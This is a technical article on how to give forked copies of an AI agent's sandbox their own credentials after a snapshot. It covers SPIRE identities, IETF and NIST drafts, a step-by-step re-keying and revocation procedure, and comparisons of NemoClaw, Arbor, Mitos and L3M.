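Suppose the developer has just forked the example agent into A, B and C, and B needs its own repository token. If B used the simplest method, sending the Git host its copied token and asking for a replacement, the host couldn't tell whether the request came from B. A and C hold the same token, and so would a thief with a stolen snapshot.

This is a bootstrapping problem because B needs a credential to prove which copy it is, but everything it could offer as proof was already in the snapshot. B can create a new key pair after the fork, which the other copies won't have. Somebody then has to tell the Git host that the key is B's. If B does this by signing with the old SSH key, C could do the same and register its own key under B's name.

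The proof therefore has to come from outside the copied state. The host that starts the sandboxes is the natural source, because it has a record of each sandbox and a separate connection to each. It can also pass B a secret after the fork, when the other copies can no longer inherit it.

### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two parts. A central server signs identity documents, called SVIDs, and stores registration entries, each of which lists the properties a program must have to receive a particular identity. A SPIRE agent, which is an ordinary background program and has nothing to do with AI, runs on every machine and gives the documents to the programs there. On a machine rented from AWS, the process works like this:

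1. The SPIRE agent gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine.
2. It sends the document to the server, which checks it with AWS and can ask for more details, such as the machine's tags.
3. The server gives the SPIRE agent its own SVID and the registration entries for that machine.
4. The SPIRE agent requests SVIDs for the programs in those entries and keeps them ready.
5. A program on the machine asks for an identity through a local socket.
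6. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up properties such as its user ID, its file path or the Kubernetes account it runs under.
7. It compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching SVID.

With SPIRE, the program never has to present a stored secret, so a copied secret gives a clone no advantage. But SPIRE doesn't automatically distinguish forks. All three copies run the same program under the same user, so they can match the same entry and receive the same SVID. The host has to create a separate entry for each fork, based on a property that only the host controls, such as a container ID.

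The SPIRE agent also has to run outside the sandbox. If it ran inside, a memory snapshot would copy its own SVID and all the SVIDs it had cached. From the host, a microVM looks like a single process, so the SPIRE agent can't identify which program inside the sandbox made a request. It can identify the sandbox, which is enough to distinguish B from C. The AWS document alone isn't enough, because one rented machine may be hosting all three sandboxes.

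When no platform can identify a machine, SPIRE's server can generate a join token that expires after one use. A host could give each fork its own token after the fork starts. If the snapshot already contained the token, the first copy to connect would get the identity.

An SVID is useful only to services that accept it or exchange it for their own tokens. For other services, the developer needs a coordinator, a program outside the sandboxes with permission to create and revoke tokens. An agent that took over the coordinator could give itself any credential, so agents must not be able to reach the coordinator's administrative functions. Every design of this kind assumes an honest host, since a dishonest one could start a second B and vouch for both.

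### What the IETF and NIST have proposed

Standards bodies are working on identities for AI agents but mostly haven't addressed copies. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to it. Under the draft, credentials should be short-lived, and the system should check the agent's environment whenever it issues or renews one. The language model must never have access to credentials.

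The draft doesn't mention clones, forks or snapshots, so a reader could apply its rule to three forks as one agent with one identifier or as three agents that each need their own. Its environment check would be a good place to settle this, because the issuer could check with the host whether an instance is the one it registered. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

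The US standards agency NIST began a similar project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A later NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and argues that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials. By that principle each fork should have its own credentials, but the post discusses people who share their logins with agents, not copied agents. In November 2026, NCCoE was still asking for comments on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had not issued guidance.

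### A re-keying procedure

No standard gives an order for re-keying a fork, but the failures described so far suggest one. The coordinator carries out these steps for B and C and logs each one outside the sandboxes:

1. Block the network before the fork starts running, and leave open only a channel to the host. The snapshot may contain a half-finished request, such as a payment, which B and C would otherwise both send.
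2. Assign a new identifier and record which snapshot the fork came from. The coordinator needs the identifier to label the credentials it is about to request.
3. Refresh the random-number generators in the kernel and, as Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* advises, in every application that has its own. Wait until the fork confirms this, because otherwise B and C might generate identical keys.
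4. Create new keys and issue new credentials, with fewer permissions where possible. B needs to push to its own branch, not to the whole repository.
5. Load the new credentials into the running programs and delete the copied ones. Deletion alone doesn't make the old ones safe, because the snapshot still contains them.
6. Revoke the copied credentials at their issuers, once every copy that should continue has its replacements.
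7. Close the copied network connections and open new ones with the new credentials.
8. Verify the result. B makes a harmless request with each new credential, and the coordinator checks that the service identifies the caller as B. It also checks that the services now refuse the old credentials.
9. Open the network to the services the fork needs, and let it start work.

In steps 7 and 8, the host has to let the fork reach the services it is testing, but no others. The coordinator should wait until all the copies have their credentials before running the checks in step 8. Some issuers cancel a user's older login when the same user logs in again, so B's login could pass its test and then stop working when C logs in. One-use tokens need a different check, because trying the old approval token would trigger the release if revocation had failed. The coordinator should ask the deployment service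 for the token's status instead.

A needs new credentials too. It can keep working until step 6, but switching to the new credentials may interrupt it. If its running programs can't reload the repository token, the developer has to restart them, which loses some of the working state that a memory snapshot was meant to preserve. Programs that fetch the token from a helper outside the sandbox each time they need it don't have to be restarted.

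Generating keys is less error-prone outside the fork. The SPIRE agent, for example, creates the private keys for programs' certificates. If the SPIRE agent runs on the host, those keys don't depend on the clone's random numbers. The host then has the private keys too, but it can already read the sandbox's memory.

Re-keying can take longer than forking. Mitos (2026), an open-source system for forking microVMs, reports a typical time of about 104 milliseconds from the start of a fork to its first completed command. A coordinator that contacts four outside services may need seconds. The coordinator can save time by requesting bearer tokens while the sandboxes load and holding them until step 4, but it can't request a key-bound token until that token's key exists.

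### Whether to revoke or issue first

The procedure issues new credentials before revoking the old ones, so A never loses access. In the meantime the old credentials remain valid, but B and C can't use them because their networks are blocked. If the developer suspects that somebody has stolen the snapshot, they should revoke the old credentials first, because interrupting A's work does less harm than giving the thief more time.

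The choice also determines what happens if the coordinator crashes partway through:

| When it crashes | Result | What to do after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens issued, old one not yet revoked | A still works, but the old token also works for anyone with the snapshot | Revoke the old token |
| Old token revoked, new ones not yet issued | No copy can push code | Issue the new tokens |
| Issuer created a token, but its reply got lost | A valid token exists that no copy received | Find the token by its label, revoke it and issue another |
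| All steps done except opening the network | B and C are idle | Repeat the checks and open the network |

To recover from a crash, the coordinator has to log each step before attempting it. If it logged the step only afterwards, a crash in between could leave a valid token with no record that anyone had requested it. Such an orphaned token is hard to find if the issuer gives every token the same name.

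B and C have done no work before step 9, so the coordinator can also delete them, revoke everything labelled with their identifiers, and start two new forks from the same snapshot. This is often simpler than working out how far each fork got. It isn't an option for A, which may have hours of unsaved progress.

If the reply to a token request is lost, a coordinator can safely request a second token because it can revoke the first. A lost reply is more serious for a payment, which Agent libOS would not repeat automatically.

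Revocation may not take effect immediately. Kasselman and colleagues explain that a service can either ask the issuer whether a token is still valid or check a signed token itself. If the service checks the token itself, a revoked token may continue to work until it expires. If the old token has 12 minutes left, the coordinator has to wait 12 minutes before step 8 can succeed, or accept the risk until then. The draft also describes a way for issuers to notify services of a revocation, after which the services must stop accepting the token.

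Finally, the host should block snapshots during re-keying, because a snapshot taken between steps 4 and 5 would contain both the old and the new credentials.

### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw avoids part of the problem by leaving certain credentials out of its snapshots. It can run OpenClaw, which connects to a local server called a gateway. The snapshots omit each OpenClaw installation's device key and the tokens it receives when it pairs with the gateway.

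When a user restores a snapshot into a new sandbox, NemoClaw pairs the sandbox with its gateway, then checks the pairing by running the agent with authentication. This is a better test than looking for a token file, because the file may contain a token the gateway rejects. If the check fails, the command reports an error but leaves the restored files in place, and the user has to retry the pairing before running the agent.

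NemoClaw prevents any pairing files in older snapshots from overwriting the ones in the destination. It also gives current settings for the gateway and credential placeholders priority over those in the snapshot. Restoring an old snapshot therefore brings back the agent's work but not its old connection to the gateway.

These snapshots contain files and settings, not running memory, so NemoClaw doesn't have to deal with copied random-number generators or open connections. The exclusion covers only OpenClaw's own device keys and pairing tokens. If the example agent's conversation were in a saved directory, pairing the clone again would not change the payment key in that conversation.

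### Arbor's five steps

Arbor is a small open-source project that forks whole microVMs, memory included. Arbor starts each fork in quarantine, with outgoing network traffic blocked and the tokens for attaching to the original sandbox invalidated. It then carries out five "reseal" steps:

1. Raise the identity epoch, a number that distinguishes the fork from its source.
2. Replace the session tokens.
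3. Sign new preview links, the web addresses at which people view what is running in the sandbox.
4. Revoke the fork's permissions to use secrets and issue new ones.
5. Refresh the fork's random-number generator, over a direct channel from the host.

The real API keys stay in a proxy on the host, so step 4 replaces only the fork's permission to use them through the proxy. This is much easier than asking an outside service for a new key, but the service still receives the same key for every fork.

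Arbor refreshes randomness last, whereas the procedure above refreshes it before creating any keys. Arbor's website doesn't explain why. Its order is probably safe for the first four steps, because the components that handle tokens, links and permissions run outside the microVM and don't use the microVM's random number generator.

Blocking the network doesn't stop a fork's programs from running during quarantine. If the snapshot caught a program just before it generated an SSH key, both forks could then generate the same key, and the later refresh of the kernel's random number generator wouldn't change it. This can't happen if Arbor keeps the programs paused until the fifth step, when that refresh occurs. Otherwise, moving the refresh to the start would remove this risk with little downside. Even then, refreshing the kernel's generator wouldn't reset one inside an application, so Arbor's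 claim that the step eliminates the problem is too strong.

The five steps also don't replace credentials that the agent stores inside the sandbox. The example on Arbor's website downloads a repository over SSH, which normally requires a private key. If that key is in the sandbox, every fork has it.

The evidence for Arbor is thin. Its roadmap marks the fork procedure as complete, but a May 2026 copy of its README lists integration tests for it among the contributions wanted. Arbor had published no releases at that time. The README's sample request turns on quarantine and resealing as separate options, which suggests that a caller might be able to leave them off, although the website describes them as applying to every fork.

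### Mitos and forks that hold secrets

Mitos is stricter and refuses to fork a running sandbox that holds secrets unless the user explicitly allows it. In a June version, the user did this with a setting called `allowSecretInheritance`, and the Mitos sample code included the warning "forks duplicate memory" next to it. Mitos supplies credentials when somebody starts using a prepared sandbox, so the template's snapshot doesn't contain them.

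This default makes the developer think about secrets before forking. It presumably works only for secrets that Mitos supplied, since a pasted key or a website cookie would be hard to detect. A developer who turns the setting on gets copied credentials and still has to replace them.

Mitos has published more tests than Arbor. One test starts two forks from the same snapshot and checks that they have different network-card and IP addresses, and that neither keeps the template's network-card address. Another checks that the system cleans up correctly after its fork service crashes. These tests cover steps 1 and 2 of the re-keying procedure better than steps 4 to 6. According to Mitos, nobody outside the project has reviewed its security, and users should not yet run untrusted code on it in production.

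### L3M's limits on permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime developed at Amazon that focuses on what a fork may do. Each agent has a grant, a record of its permissions that it can't edit. When an agent starts, the runtime reads the grant and creates a token for each permission, such as access to one directory or to part of the network. Every tool call needs the matching token.

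A fork can start from any point in another agent's history. It gets the conversation up to that point and a copy of the source's standing instructions, but its grant, the set of permissions it is given, can be no wider than the source's. The runtime creates the fork's tokens from that grant instead of copying them from the source. Eisenach and colleagues proved in the language Lean that starting an agent creates tokens only for permissions in its grant, and that a narrower grant never produces a token that a wider one would not. They did not prove that an agent can't forge a token, and rely on the software's build process to prevent forgery.

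A "no wider" limit still lets both agents have the same permission, so somebody has to narrow the grant for actions that should happen only once. L3M's tokens also work only within L3M, so a narrower grant doesn't invalidate the payment key that a fork inherits with the example conversation.

In L3M, retiring a forked agent ends its authority by deleting its grant. Nothing can run as that agent again, but its history remains available.

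| Design | What a fork gets | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Files without device keys or pairing tokens | New pairing, then an authenticated test run | NVIDIA's documentation |
| Arbor | The whole machine, with new tokens and permissions | Network blocked until five steps finish | The project's own description |
| Mitos | The whole machine | Refuses to fork if the source holds secrets, unless the user opts in | Tests of network addresses and crash recovery |
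| L3M | Conversation and standing instructions | Permissions no wider than the source's | Computer-checked proofs of central permission rules |

Of the four, only Arbor describes replacing credentials in a machine copied along with its memory, but it has the weakest evidence. NemoClaw has the most convincing final check. The approaches are compatible, so a host could quarantine forks as Arbor does and release each one only after an authenticated test.

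### One key for each account

Some services allow only one API key per account, so B and C can't each have their own. If the service also cancels the old key when it creates a new one, A will have no working key until the replacement arrives.

The developer then has three reasonable choices: give the key to one copy, open a separate account for each copy, or let all the copies use the key through an egress proxy. Separate accounts may cost more and divide data that should be together.

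### Secrets in the conversation

Only the payment service can make the pasted key useless, by revoking it, and someone first has to notice the key in the conversation. Searching for known key formats will find many API keys but miss an ordinary password, so it is worth asking the developer before the fork whether the conversation contains any secrets.

Some secrets have no issuer that can revoke them. If the agent read the key to an encrypted backup, the owner can re-encrypt the data with a new key, but anyone with the old backup and the old key can still read it. Confidential facts, such as a customer's medical history, can't be replaced. If the forks shouldn't have such information, the developer has to start them from a point before it entered the conversation.

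### Open connections

A memory snapshot also copies the state of open network connections. Brooker and colleagues point out in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* that common protocols assume each connection has one client. If B continues A's connection to a database, the server may receive two different messages with the same sequence number. Opening new connections avoids this but can noticeably slow the restore.

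AWS tells customers of its MicroVM service to check connections after a start and reopen them if necessary. It says its own developer libraries usually do this automatically. Other programs may wait on a dead connection until it times out, so the coordinator should explicitly close copied connections.

Revoking a credential doesn't necessarily end connections already opened with it. An SSH server normally checks the key only at login, so if A is logged in to the test server when the developer removes its old key, the session continues. That lets A keep working, but a thief who logged in earlier with the stolen key also stays connected. After revoking a key, the developer should therefore also end existing sessions on the server.

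### Snapshots restored later

Giving B new credentials doesn't change the snapshot it came from, so any copy later restored from that snapshot will hold the original credentials. Those credentials will fail if the coordinator has revoked them, which is another reason to revoke them rather than only delete them from the forks. The host should put every later restore through the same procedure, even if only one copy will run.

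Later snapshots can duplicate the new credentials too. Vercel, for example, saves a sandbox's files whenever a session stops, so a new SSH key stored in a file would be in a snapshot as soon as the fork finished. The coordinator should revoke each fork's credentials when its work ends. It should also record which credentials each snapshot contains, by label, not value, so the developer can look up what to revoke if a snapshot leaks.

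### The three-way fork after re-keying

In the example, A will make any payments and handle the release, while B and C only write and test their fixes. A and B need the test server, and only A needs the command-line tool that uses the OAuth login. All three read the web dashboard, which allows parallel sessions. A gets the remaining $60 of the payment budget.

| Item | A | B | C | The copied original |
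|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | New, for A's branch only | New, for B's branch only | New, for C's branch only | Revoked |
| SSH key | New | New | None | Removed from the test server's list |
| OAuth refresh token | New, from a separate login | None | None | Revoked |
| Browser cookie | Shared | Shared | Shared | Valid until the job ends, then logged out |
| Payment key | None in the sandbox; a proxy adds a new key to A's requests, up to $60 | None | None | Revoked, but still readable in all three conversations |
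| One-use approval token | New, tied to A's identifier | None | None | Cancelled |
| Session identifier | New | New | New | Kept in the log as the parent of all three |

The coordinator has to arrange eight new credentials for this fork: three repository tokens, two SSH keys, one OAuth login, one payment key and one approval. It can probably get the repository tokens and SSH keys without help. The developer has to complete the OAuth login, and also has to create the payment key if the payment service issues keys only through its website. A person also has to approve the release again unless the deployment service can transfer an unused approval.
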